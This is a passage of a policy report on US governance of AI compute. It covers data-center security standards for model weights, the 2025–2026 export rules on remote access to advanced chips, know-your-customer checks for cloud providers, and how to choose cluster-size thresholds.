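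Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for three paragraphs of the conditions for approved data centers. Days before the May deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. As Holland & Knight explain, the new rule that rescinded it also abolished the license requirement for model weights and the program for approving data centers, which included the security conditions. BIS now focuses instead on who the foreign data centers' customers are.

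No company ever had to meet the conditions, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. They had one clear advantage over a simple mandate: a data center that wanted more chips would have had a strong reason to prove it was secure, and BIS could have withheld future shipments if its security lapsed. This incentive would be much harder to create within the United States, because an American company doesn't need an export license to buy chips for a cluster in Ohio.

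### Deals and leases

After dropping the general rule, the Trump administration negotiated security terms with individual buyers. Its May 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users of the chips, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq. That November, the Commerce Department authorized sales on similar conditions to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if each GB300 counts as a single B300, that allowance is about 1.9 billion TPP, or 119,000 H100s, more than twice the old cap for an entire country.

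Negotiation lets officials tailor the terms to each buyer and demand more from riskier ones. But other companies cannot plan around terms written for someone else, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether two buyers have to meet the same standard. A diplomatic dispute or a large investment could also influence the terms.

The government has similar freedom when it leases its own land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centers, with leases that would have required security standards for the facilities and for model weights. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025. The Energy Department has since selected four of its sites for data centers and can put security terms in each lease. Most large clusters are on private land, where the government cannot set lease terms.

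### Voluntary measures in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, invites developers to let the government test advanced models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The tests could show which models would be most dangerous if stolen, and so which clusters most need protection, but they don't make any cluster more secure.

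On September 29, the president and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but without a common standard, two companies with very different levels of protection could both pass.

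Senator Mark Warner proposed a compulsory version of the tests in July. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for refusing. Developers would have to give the agency access to the weights and the software needed to run them. If they handed over copies, there would be one more copy of each model to protect. The agency could recommend fixes but not require them.

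A companion bill could weaken security in a different way. According to King & Spalding, it would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their backup power and the fuel they store on site, and federal agencies would publish the reports. Neighbors have good reasons to want that information, but it could also help a saboteur. Congress could let the agencies publish totals and keep the details of individual sites confidential.

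### Who bears the loss from a theft

The main argument for a mandate is that a developer bears only part of the harm when someone steals its model, so it may spend too little on security. Suppose, using invented figures, that better security would cost a company $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $200 million, it can expect to save $20 million a year, which is less than the security would cost. If the thief would also do $1 billion of damage to other people, the total expected saving is $120 million a year, and the spending is worthwhile for society as a whole.

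The gap between the developer's loss and the harm to others may be especially wide when the thief is a foreign state. A rival company would use a stolen model to win customers from the developer. An intelligence service might use it to break into power companies, which would do the developer no harm beyond embarrassment. A cloud company that hosts someone else's weights has even less at stake, unless its contract makes it liable.

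Skeptics can reply that the private loss is growing quickly. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of leading models' value to come from speeding up their developers' own research. Such a company would lose far more than $200 million to a thief, and might buy strong protection without a law. But strong protection slows researchers down, and a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind its competitors. A mandate removes that disadvantage against American competitors but not foreign ones.

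Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways to improve security, drawing on seven American compliance programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect the best protection from a law that requires high-risk developers to register their models, submit security plans, and accept inspections and government attempts to break in. A regulator could suspend the operations of developers that failed. They expect this option to burden companies most. They rank conditions on federal contracts second for security, an industry certificate third and voluntary cooperation last.

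These ratings are informed judgments about programs that don't exist yet. Mitch and colleagues also found that existing programs work less well when any major part is weak, whether that is the requirements, the inspections, the penalties or the agency in charge. A strict law with few qualified inspectors could easily be less effective than a good set of contract terms.

### What the top levels cost

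Much of the cost of high security comes from slower work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or impossible. At level 5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. If a cluster's chips cost $1.5 billion and last five years, they cost more than $800,000 a day, so a week of delay would waste nearly $6 million.

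These costs make level 5 a poor general requirement for the near future. Nobody has met that standard, so Congress could not sensibly fine a company for missing it. Congress could require level 2 or 3 now, which large developers can easily afford, and have them prepare for higher levels, since some measures take years. An owner can add monitoring software to a finished building, but adding radio shielding or replacing every chip is much harder.

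No matter how much it spends, a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency does, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for level 5. If it isn't, a mandate would also commit the government to helping.

### Whether size is the right trigger

A cluster's size is a poor guide to the value of what it holds. A company could use 100,000 chips to recommend videos, while a few dozen chips elsewhere ran a model that could design weapons. The same weights may also be stored at a training site, in a research office and at many smaller sites that serve users. If security duties applied only to the largest site, a thief would choose another one. To protect weights, it makes more sense to base the duty on what the model can do and apply it to every copy. Warner's bill defines the models it covers by capability, and Mitch and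 colleagues would sort developers by risk.

Size still has an important advantage because the owner knows it before construction begins. Nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists, and by then the building's walls and wiring are in place. Congress could therefore use size to decide which new buildings need features that are hard to add later, and capability to decide how strictly a developer must guard a model.

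### Keeping a standard current

Compliance with a detailed list of security measures is easy to check, but the list soon goes out of date. RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defenses to change rapidly, and noted that states often use new methods of attack for years before anyone else discovers them. AI may also make attackers more capable. If a model can find software flaws as well as an expert team can, a small criminal group could become as dangerous as the syndicates that level 3 is meant to stop, and a data center built for level 2 would no longer be adequate.

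A law could instead specify a result, for example that an independent team with a set budget and several months is unable to steal the weights. Owners could then choose their own defenses and replace them as attacks changed. This would work reasonably well up to level 3, where a good commercial team can imitate the likely attackers. It would work badly at level 5, because no test can reproduce a billion-dollar operation by a foreign intelligence service. At that level, regulators would still need a list of required measures and an agency with the authority and expertise to revise it.

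## Verifying who rents large amounts of computing

Security measures keep intruders out of a cluster, but they don't stop a customer from renting the same chips under an ordinary contract. A register of owners doesn't help much either, because a cluster's entry stays the same when its customers change.

To learn who rents large amounts of computing, the government would need cloud companies to identify their customers. In 2023, researchers worked out how such a requirement might operate. The federal government has since proposed a version for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it apparently never finalized that rule. It has also issued a version for data centers abroad.

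### Customer checks on the banking model

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim adapted the checks that banks make on their clients. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Under their scheme:

1. The government works with industry to set a threshold in total operations, and revises it regularly.
2. When a customer's use is large enough, the provider establishes who the customer is and looks for signs of fraud.
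3. The provider keeps records of the customer's identity and use.
4. The provider reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has specified. The government can require it to deny them access.

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figure they need to apply the threshold. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for training runs in BIS's 2024 proposal.

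To establish who a customer is, a cloud company would have to identify the firm's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, sometimes through a chain of other companies. A firm can have a director, an office and a bank account without naming that person in any of its documents. Banks already look for beneficial owners, and cloud companies usually have less experience doing so.

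The provider would report only high-risk customers, so most customers' names would stay with the provider. This protects privacy better than a list of every large customer, but it relies on officials' profile of a high-risk customer. If the profile omits a kind of dangerous customer, the provider has no reason to report one.

Providers would also have to cooperate, since a customer could stay below the threshold at each company by splitting its computing among several. Sharing customer information with competitors may raise antitrust problems, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. They would put the staff who run the scheme in the Commerce Department, and they want other countries to adopt similar rules so that customers can't avoid the scheme by renting abroad.

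### Why not ban Chinese customers?

When Egan and Heim wrote, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still use one over the internet. A bill introduced in the House in July 2023 would have prohibited supporting remote use of these chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, which they thought would cost American cloud companies business while China built up its own industry or found other suppliers.

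They also argued that renting gives the government finer control than selling does. Nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. The government could therefore restrict the few customers who use large amounts of computing without affecting small ones.

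A cloud company can't take back what a customer has already made. If a customer trains a model for two months and downloads the weights, ending the contract in the third month achieves very little. The company therefore has to verify customers before a large training run, or at least early in it.

### What a cloud company can see

A provider may know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines how much a provider could find out without reading the customer's code or data.

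A cloud provider could probably determine how much computing a job has used and roughly what kind of job it is. It could get the amount from billing records and basic data on how heavily the hardware is used, and infer the kind of job from the pattern of that use. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and exchange updates to the model at regular intervals. A service that answers users' questions is busier at some hours than at others, and its machines exchange less data with one another.

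A customer could disguise a training run, for example by adding pauses or useless network traffic. This would waste expensive chip time, but Heim and colleagues list resistance to such tricks as a problem that still needs work. The growth of reinforcement learning has probably also made workloads harder to classify, because a model's practice attempts closely resemble answers to users.

A provider can't currently tell what kind of data a customer trains on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without looking directly at the customer's code and data, which customers have good reasons to refuse. Confidential computing, the encrypted processing that RAND recommends for protecting weights, might eventually let a customer prove such a fact without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say this needs more research and development.

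Given these limits, a law can reasonably hold a provider responsible for accurately reporting who its customers are and how much computing it sold them. If the law also requires the provider to report what the computing is for, the provider will mostly be passing on what customers told it.

Heim and colleagues nevertheless want providers not only to keep records but also to verify some of what customers report and, in some cases, refuse service to those who break the rules. Airlines already do this for governments when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some. But a company's ownership is harder to check than a passenger's government-issued passport, because the ownership papers may come from a country that never verifies them.

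### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The first federal attempt to verify who rents computing was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers by the hour, attacking from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a sufficiently capable AI model.

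BIS published a proposed rule covering both orders on January 29, 2024. It would have required each American provider to run what Heim and colleagues describe as essentially a know-your-customer program for foreign customers. Providers would have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. Owners could easily avoid a fixed percentage, since five people with 20% each would all fall below it, so the proposal also counted anyone with substantial control.

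The identification requirement applied to rentals of any size. A foreign student renting one small server would have had to verify their identity, and so in practice would many Americans, because a provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has checked. Covering small rentals makes sense for catching hackers, since an attack may need only one server, but it is far broader than AI oversight requires. Egan and Heim's threshold would have exempted nearly all of these customers.

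BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he also ended its instruction to report foreign training runs. His 2021 order does not depend on the revoked one, so BIS could still finish the part of the rule about identifying customers.

### Renting abroad, 2023 to 2026

Export controls had created a market for rented chips outside the United States. In October 2023, BIS required companies to get a license before sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. This wording plainly covered a purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but it did not expressly cover a Singaporean data center that bought the chips and rented them to that subsidiary.

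According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and data centers there sold computing to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled onward, but the publication notes that there was little need to smuggle them if renting was legal.

BIS's guidance of May 2025 did not restrict most renting of computing to Chinese companies, such as for training an ordinary commercial chatbot. BIS warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters seldom know this about a cloud company's customers.

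In January 2026, BIS loosened the rules on selling certain chips to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency now reviews license applications for certain lower-performance chips case by case. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an exporter has to verify customer checks, physical security, and limits on remote access and on moving model weights. It also has to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is. For a data center in China, that list could include nearly every customer.

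BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its 2023 license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Some exporters had doubted this after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. By the summer of 2026, a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia clearly needed a license to obtain advanced chips, but the rules on renting them were still unclear.

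### The export rule of November 2026

BIS closed most of that gap on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

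A company now needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the capacity of 758 H100s) to covered companies. Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists many others, including Iran, Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon.

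| Who | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that knows a foreign data center is or will be over the threshold | Get a license | Before shipping |
| Supplier that needs no license | Obtain information about the data center's customer checks, and warn the buyer that later changes of use may need a license | Before or at the time of shipping |
| Data center that goes over the threshold with chips it already has | Get a license | Before the change |
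| Data center that was already providing a "significant volume" to covered companies | Get a license or stop | By February 17, 2027 |
| Supplier to a US-headquartered buyer in Malaysia or four other countries | Report the shipment to BIS | First business day of the next month |

BIS decides license applications case by case. The usual license exceptions do not apply unless BIS says otherwise, and a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own servers, according to National Law Review.

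#### When a supplier "knows"

A supplier takes a risk if it tries to avoid the license requirement by asking no questions. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. The supplier also has to find out how the data center checks its customers, in particular whether it looks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the covered countries.

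If the data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centers a strong reason to answer, because they may otherwise be unable to buy chips.

The ownership question is broader than the license requirement as most law firms describe it. A Singaporean company with a 30% Chinese shareholder has no parent in China, so it might not count toward the 12 million. But a careful supplier would still want to know about the shareholder, who has some indirect influence. Holland & Knight read the diligence note as extending "ultimate parent" from ownership to control. If BIS reads it that way too, some customers with minority Chinese investors could count.

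#### Customers who work for someone else

A Chinese company might ask a foreign AI developer to rent the chips and train a model for it. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a covered company. BIS explains that this includes renting to a developer that trains or helps train a model for such a company, or that provides models to one.

The last of these could apply very broadly. A French developer might rent 5,000 H100s in Sweden and sell access to its model to thousands of businesses, including a Chinese-owned carmaker. The carmaker is a covered company, but its share of the 5,000 chips may be less than one chip. On one reading only that share counts, while on another all 5,000 chips do, and the data center needs a license because of one small customer it has never dealt with. BIS could settle this with a one-sentence clarification, and would probably have to before most operators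 could comply with confidence.

A data center operator can't learn any of this from its own hardware, so it has to ask the developer, who must be willing to answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle anyone to the information, so companies may have to renegotiate them.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is also difficult to verify. It applies only if the computing serves no other purpose, and the supplier must file a report with BIS to use it. A data center can confirm who rents the machines and how much they use, but it may not be able to confirm that a customer who says it is ranking videos never uses the machines to train a video-generation model.

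#### The five countries

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license whatever their use, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips there. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments monthly.

Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An official could add up these reports to estimate how much computing each American company has sent to each of the five countries. The reports are the closest thing in the rule to a register, although they record shipments rather than clusters and omit chips that arrived earlier.

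An American company gets no such exemption from the rule on data centers. WilmerHale points out that it needs a license if it runs a data center in Malaysia and provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned customers there.

### A data center in Malaysia

A Malaysian-owned data center with 5,000 H100s might rent 500 to a company in Singapore and another 500 to a company in Kuala Lumpur, when both tenants belong to the same parent company in Shenzhen.

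Neither tenant is formally a Chinese company, but both count because each has an ultimate parent in China. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so each tenant receives about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they receive about 15.8 million, which is above it. The operator therefore has to know whether to combine their totals.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve whether to add together the computing rented by affiliates of the same parent. The plural "companies" favors adding it, and so does the common parent, because otherwise a Chinese company could rent any amount of computing by setting up a new affiliate for every 757 chips. An operator that counted each affiliate separately would take a considerable risk to keep one customer.

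If the operator does add them together, what it must do depends on when the leases began:

- If it was already serving both tenants before November 19, it needs a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. It must have the license by then, and an application in progress is not enough. This assumes that a "significant volume" means more than 12 million TPP. The rule does not define the phrase, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) considers the assumption reasonable.
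- If the second lease begins in January 2027, the operator needs a license before it begins. Nobody has moved a chip, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia.
- If the operator orders another 1,000 H100s, the shipment needs a license because it is going to Malaysia. The supplier also has to ask about the data center's customers, and the two tenants should come up in the answer.

The operator could stay under the threshold on either reading by cutting each lease to 378 chips, or 756 in total. Moving one tenant to a second building that shares work with the first would not help, because BIS would count the two buildings as linked. Replacing the H100s with the same number of B200s would put each tenant over the threshold on its own, since 500 B200s have 18 million TPP.

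The size of the data center also matters because BIS says the 2023 rule already required a license if a covered company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing. The two tenants here use 20%. If the data center had only 1,800 chips, they would use 56%, and the supplier might have broken the 2023 rule when it shipped the chips, if BIS counts the affiliates together and the supplier knew about the leases.

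### Ways around the checks

A Chinese company that wanted more chips than it could get licenses for might use a shell company to hide its identity. It could pay a Singaporean resident to set up a firm, hold the shares and sign the lease. The ownership papers would then show no connection with China.

A data center can look for other signs of deception. The customer may be a month-old firm with two employees that wants 2,000 AI chips, its money may come from an unrelated company, or its engineers may log in during Chinese working hours or from Chinese addresses. None of these signs is conclusive, and a careful customer can hide most of them by routing its traffic through a third country and building up a business history. Banks have looked for the same kinds of deception for decades and still miss much of it.

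A data center paid by the customer also has mixed motives, because looking too closely could lose it a large contract and lose its supplier a sale. The presumption of knowledge corrects this when a data center gives no information, but one that makes superficial checks and produces tidy records may still satisfy its supplier. Much will depend on how strictly BIS examines those records.

Splitting the work among several providers requires no deception, because the threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, not to a customer's total. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, in ten countries, without any operator needing a license. At 40% of top speed, the 7,570 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 13 months.

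Training one large model across ten distant sites is difficult, as any distributed run is, and one could also argue that the customer had linked the data centers itself. But the company could easily give each site a separate job, such as answering users in one region or producing practice attempts for reinforcement learning. No operator would see the total, because each knows only its own customers.

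Egan and Heim anticipated that customers might split their rentals among providers, so they wanted providers to cooperate. BIS could address this more directly by requiring every data center to report covered customers above a lower threshold, perhaps 100 H100s, and adding up the reports itself. This would add paperwork and require foreign companies to send customer lists to the US government, which many would resist. The rule currently contains no such general duty.

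BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or penalties on the companies involved, according to Legal 500. This pressure may partly explain Malaysia's plan for a disclosure law. A government has powers that a chip supplier lacks, such as demanding bank records, so its help could make shell companies much easier to find.

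### Privacy and cost

Egan and Heim argue that customer checks need not reduce privacy, because a cloud company already knows how much computing each customer uses. This holds while the information stays with the company, but customers lose privacy if the company has to pass it on. A list of who rents how many chips shows which start-ups are growing and which large firms are about to train something new.

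Under the November rule, much of the information about data centers' customers goes to private suppliers instead of the government. A server maker may deal with dozens of competing data centers, and each now has to explain its customer checks and answer questions about who owns its customers. A confidentiality agreement or local privacy law may prohibit some of those answers, and the rule treats data centers that can't answer in much the same way as those that refuse. An independent auditor could solve part of the problem by checking the customer list and telling the supplier only whether the total for covered companies exceeds 12 million TPP, but BIS would have to accept that as sufficient.

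The cost of the checks depends mainly on how many customers a provider has to check. A provider that investigates only customers spending tens of millions of dollars can afford to do it properly. Renting 757 H100s costs about $13 million a year at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, but small customers still count toward the November threshold because a data center has to add covered customers together, or at least can't safely assume otherwise. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base. A provider that rents to 2,000 businesses therefore has to know something about the ownership of each one.

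Some operators will find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection. Banks have similarly turned away customers from countries they consider risky, including many who had done nothing wrong. A Malaysian hospital with a Chinese investor and 16 rented chips poses no threat, but the operator gains little by keeping it as a customer and could lose its own chip supply if it misjudges the hospital.

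Turning customers away also has the drawback that Egan and Heim predicted for a ban. Chinese companies that can't rent American chips will buy more Chinese ones, if they can get them, and the money will help Chinese chip designers improve. Supporters of the rule can reply that China was going to build its own industry anyway, and that Chinese developers train better models in the meantime if they can rent the best American hardware. The size of both effects depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, and a threshold that lets smaller customers keep renting reduces both.

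### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology, but renting out computing is a service. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives the results. According to WilmerHale, BIS once advised that providing computational capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit anything to the user.

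The new rule gets around this by regulating how the chip is used. If a Chinese-owned company starts using a chip in Malaysia, the chip's use changes from permitted to prohibited, and BIS calls that change a transfer. This interpretation has some support. Export rules have long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, for example in nuclear and missile programs, and the 2018 act expressly deals with dangerous end uses. A buyer who promises to use a machine for weather forecasting and then uses it to design missiles has broken the rules, even if the machine hasn't moved.

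Critics can answer that in the missile case the problem is the buyer's own activity, whereas here the data center only uses the chip to sell computing, which BIS used to say it did not regulate. They can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. The bill has some bipartisan support, but Congress has not passed it.

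BIS's support for the bill weakens the argument that it already has this power, but doesn't disprove it. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, because a clear statute discourages lawsuits. The weakest part of the rule may be the requirement that existing data centers get a license within 90 days because, as WilmerHale notes, the rule doesn't identify what prohibition the license would lift.

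BIS's claim about the past is even more doubtful. The agency says that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China has always covered cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and that companies that violated it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable. The phrase can be read BIS's way, but the agency did not explain it for three years while a large rental business grew openly, so a supplier could reasonably have thought the business was legal.

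A court may never settle these questions. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the law that companies usually use to challenge federal rules, so a challenger would have to show that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Foreign data center operators have even less reason to sue, because they need American chips for their next expansion and BIS warns in the rule that those who continue without a license may "face future export restrictions." Most will probably comply rather than risk those restrictions, even if they consider the rule unlawful.

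### Customers inside the United States

The November rule applies when chips leave the United States, move between foreign countries, or change hands or uses within a foreign country. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it does not require domestic clusters to be registered. An American company can rent out a cluster at home without making the checks that a data center in Malaysia is expected to make under the rule.

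A Chinese-owned company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them in Ohio without one under this rule. Sanctions would stop an Iranian customer, but they don't cover most Chinese companies. American officials may worry less about computing in the United States, where they can get a court order and shut off a customer within hours if they know the customer is there.

Finishing the 2024 proposal would address only foreign customers, because the emergency powers behind it cover foreign transactions. It would not apply to an American start-up that rents 30,000 chips to train a dangerous model. Heim and colleagues suggest extending the checks to domestic customers who use enough computing to train the most advanced models. The government could try to collect information about these customers through surveys under the Defense Production Act, as BIS planned to do with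 developers. But a lasting requirement that providers verify customers and turn some away would almost certainly need a new statute.

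## Where to set the threshold

If the threshold is too high, the rule misses clusters that matter. If it is too low, owners who pose little risk have to file reports, pay for extra security or screen their customers, and officials have to process what they submit. No threshold avoids both errors, because officials can't tell from a cluster's size what its owner will do with it.

How much each error matters depends on the duty. Registering a small cluster might take its owner ten hours a year, so a low threshold for registration would waste little time. Security can cost far more. In the security section's invented example, better protection cost a company $50 million a year. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $30 million, so protecting it that well would cost more each year than the chips themselves. For 100,000 H100s, the same $50 million is less than 2% of the purchase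 price. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the general rule that, all else equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

### From 16 chips to 680,000

The thresholds that officials and researchers have suggested differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

| Proposal | Threshold in H100-equivalents | What would happen above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 16 | Chips must be in a monitored facility |
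| BIS export rule, November 2026 | 758 | A supplier needs a license if a foreign data center provides this much to Chinese-owned and other covered companies |
| Matheny's example, April 2023 | 1,000 | The company reports the cluster |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 1,700 a year per buyer | The buyer loses an exemption from licensing |
| Withdrawn export draft, lower step | 3,400 | The buyer needs approval in advance and discloses its operations |
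| Alstott's example, September 2023 | 10,000 | The owner reports the cluster, secures it and checks customers |
| BIS reporting proposal, 2024 | 50,500 to 101,000 | The company reports the cluster |
| Withdrawn export draft, upper step | 682,000 | The buyer's government gives security assurances, and the buyer invests in the United States |

Matheny and Alstott counted advanced chips of any type, so the table treats those chips as H100s. The withdrawn draft used Nvidia's GB300. The table counts each GB300 as one B300 and converts it to H100s by TPP.

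The lowest threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people. Under their draft treaty, countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. To enforce these limits, countries would require any cluster above the threshold to be kept in a monitored facility.

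Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would take five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a secret run of prohibited size would be too slow to be practical. But they would perform 10^22 in about 18 days, so the limit does much less to prevent unapproved runs of the size that countries would monitor but not prohibit.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000. They wanted it high enough to leave ordinary people alone, but low enough that a developer could not easily combine many unmonitored clusters into one large run. To make such combinations harder, they also added a memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s. Ten H200s would exceed that limit, even though they calculate no faster than ten H100s. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses and say that many of those need more study.

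The highest threshold comes from an export rule that the Commerce Department drafted in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*, shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a simplified process. Larger shipments would have needed advance approval and an export license. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer would also have had to invest in American data centers.

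The department withdrew the draft in March. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that a US official told Reuters the draft had never gone beyond an early stage. The 200,000-chip figure seems to have had more to do with bargaining than with what a cluster could train. Anyone buying that many chips spends billions of dollars and has few other suppliers, so the US government can ask for something in return.

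The proposed thresholds differ mostly because their purposes differ. A treaty against secret training needs a very low threshold, a rule about companies from rival countries can set one at hundreds of chips, and a government that wants to bargain with the largest buyers can set one high enough to exclude almost everyone else. But purpose doesn't explain why Matheny's example and the 2024 proposal differ by a factor of 50 to 100, since both called for reports under the Defense Production Act. The strictness of the duties doesn't explain it either, since Alstott asked for much more than BIS did at a far lower threshold.

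### Working back from a training run

A regulator could derive the threshold by deciding which training runs matter and estimating how long a developer would wait for one to finish. The table shows how long clusters of H100s take to complete training runs at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
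| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Developers seldom want a run to last much longer than half a year, because a competitor who starts later with newer chips and better methods may finish first. If the regulator takes 180 days (15.6 million seconds) as the limit and 10^26 operations as the run that matters, the calculation is:

10^26 operations ÷ (0.4 × 9.895 × 10^14 OP/s per chip × 15.6 million seconds) ≈ 16,200 H100s

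With 8-bit numbers, about 8,100 would be enough. Alstott's unexplained 10,000 falls between the two figures. The 2024 proposal's cluster threshold was about six times too high to include every cluster that could complete a reportable training run in 180 days, whichever number format BIS meant. Developers would still have had to report the training runs, but if one had failed to, the government might not have known that a cluster capable of the run existed.

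This method requires choosing a training run before calculating a cluster threshold, and that choice is also disputed. Heim and Koessler distinguish three options: covering only models larger than any that exist, including the current leading models, or going below them for a margin of safety. When they wrote in 2024, these options corresponded roughly to thresholds of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations. The United States had chosen 10^26 and the European Union 10^25.

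Each tenfold reduction in the training compute that concerns a regulator also divides the cluster threshold by ten, so a regulator worried about runs of 10^25 operations would want to know about clusters of 1,600 H100s. Matheny's threshold of 1,000 looks too low for the training run in his own example but reasonable for covering somewhat smaller models. Disagreements about the cluster threshold may therefore come from disagreements about which models are dangerous.

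### How many clusters exceed each level

It is hard to find out how many owners a threshold would affect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 501 large AI clusters that started operating between January 2019 and February 2025, found through company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public records. Each had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to AI and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the research group Epoch AI, which maintains the data.

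The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in such clusters. It includes about half of Meta's computing and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the companies' share.

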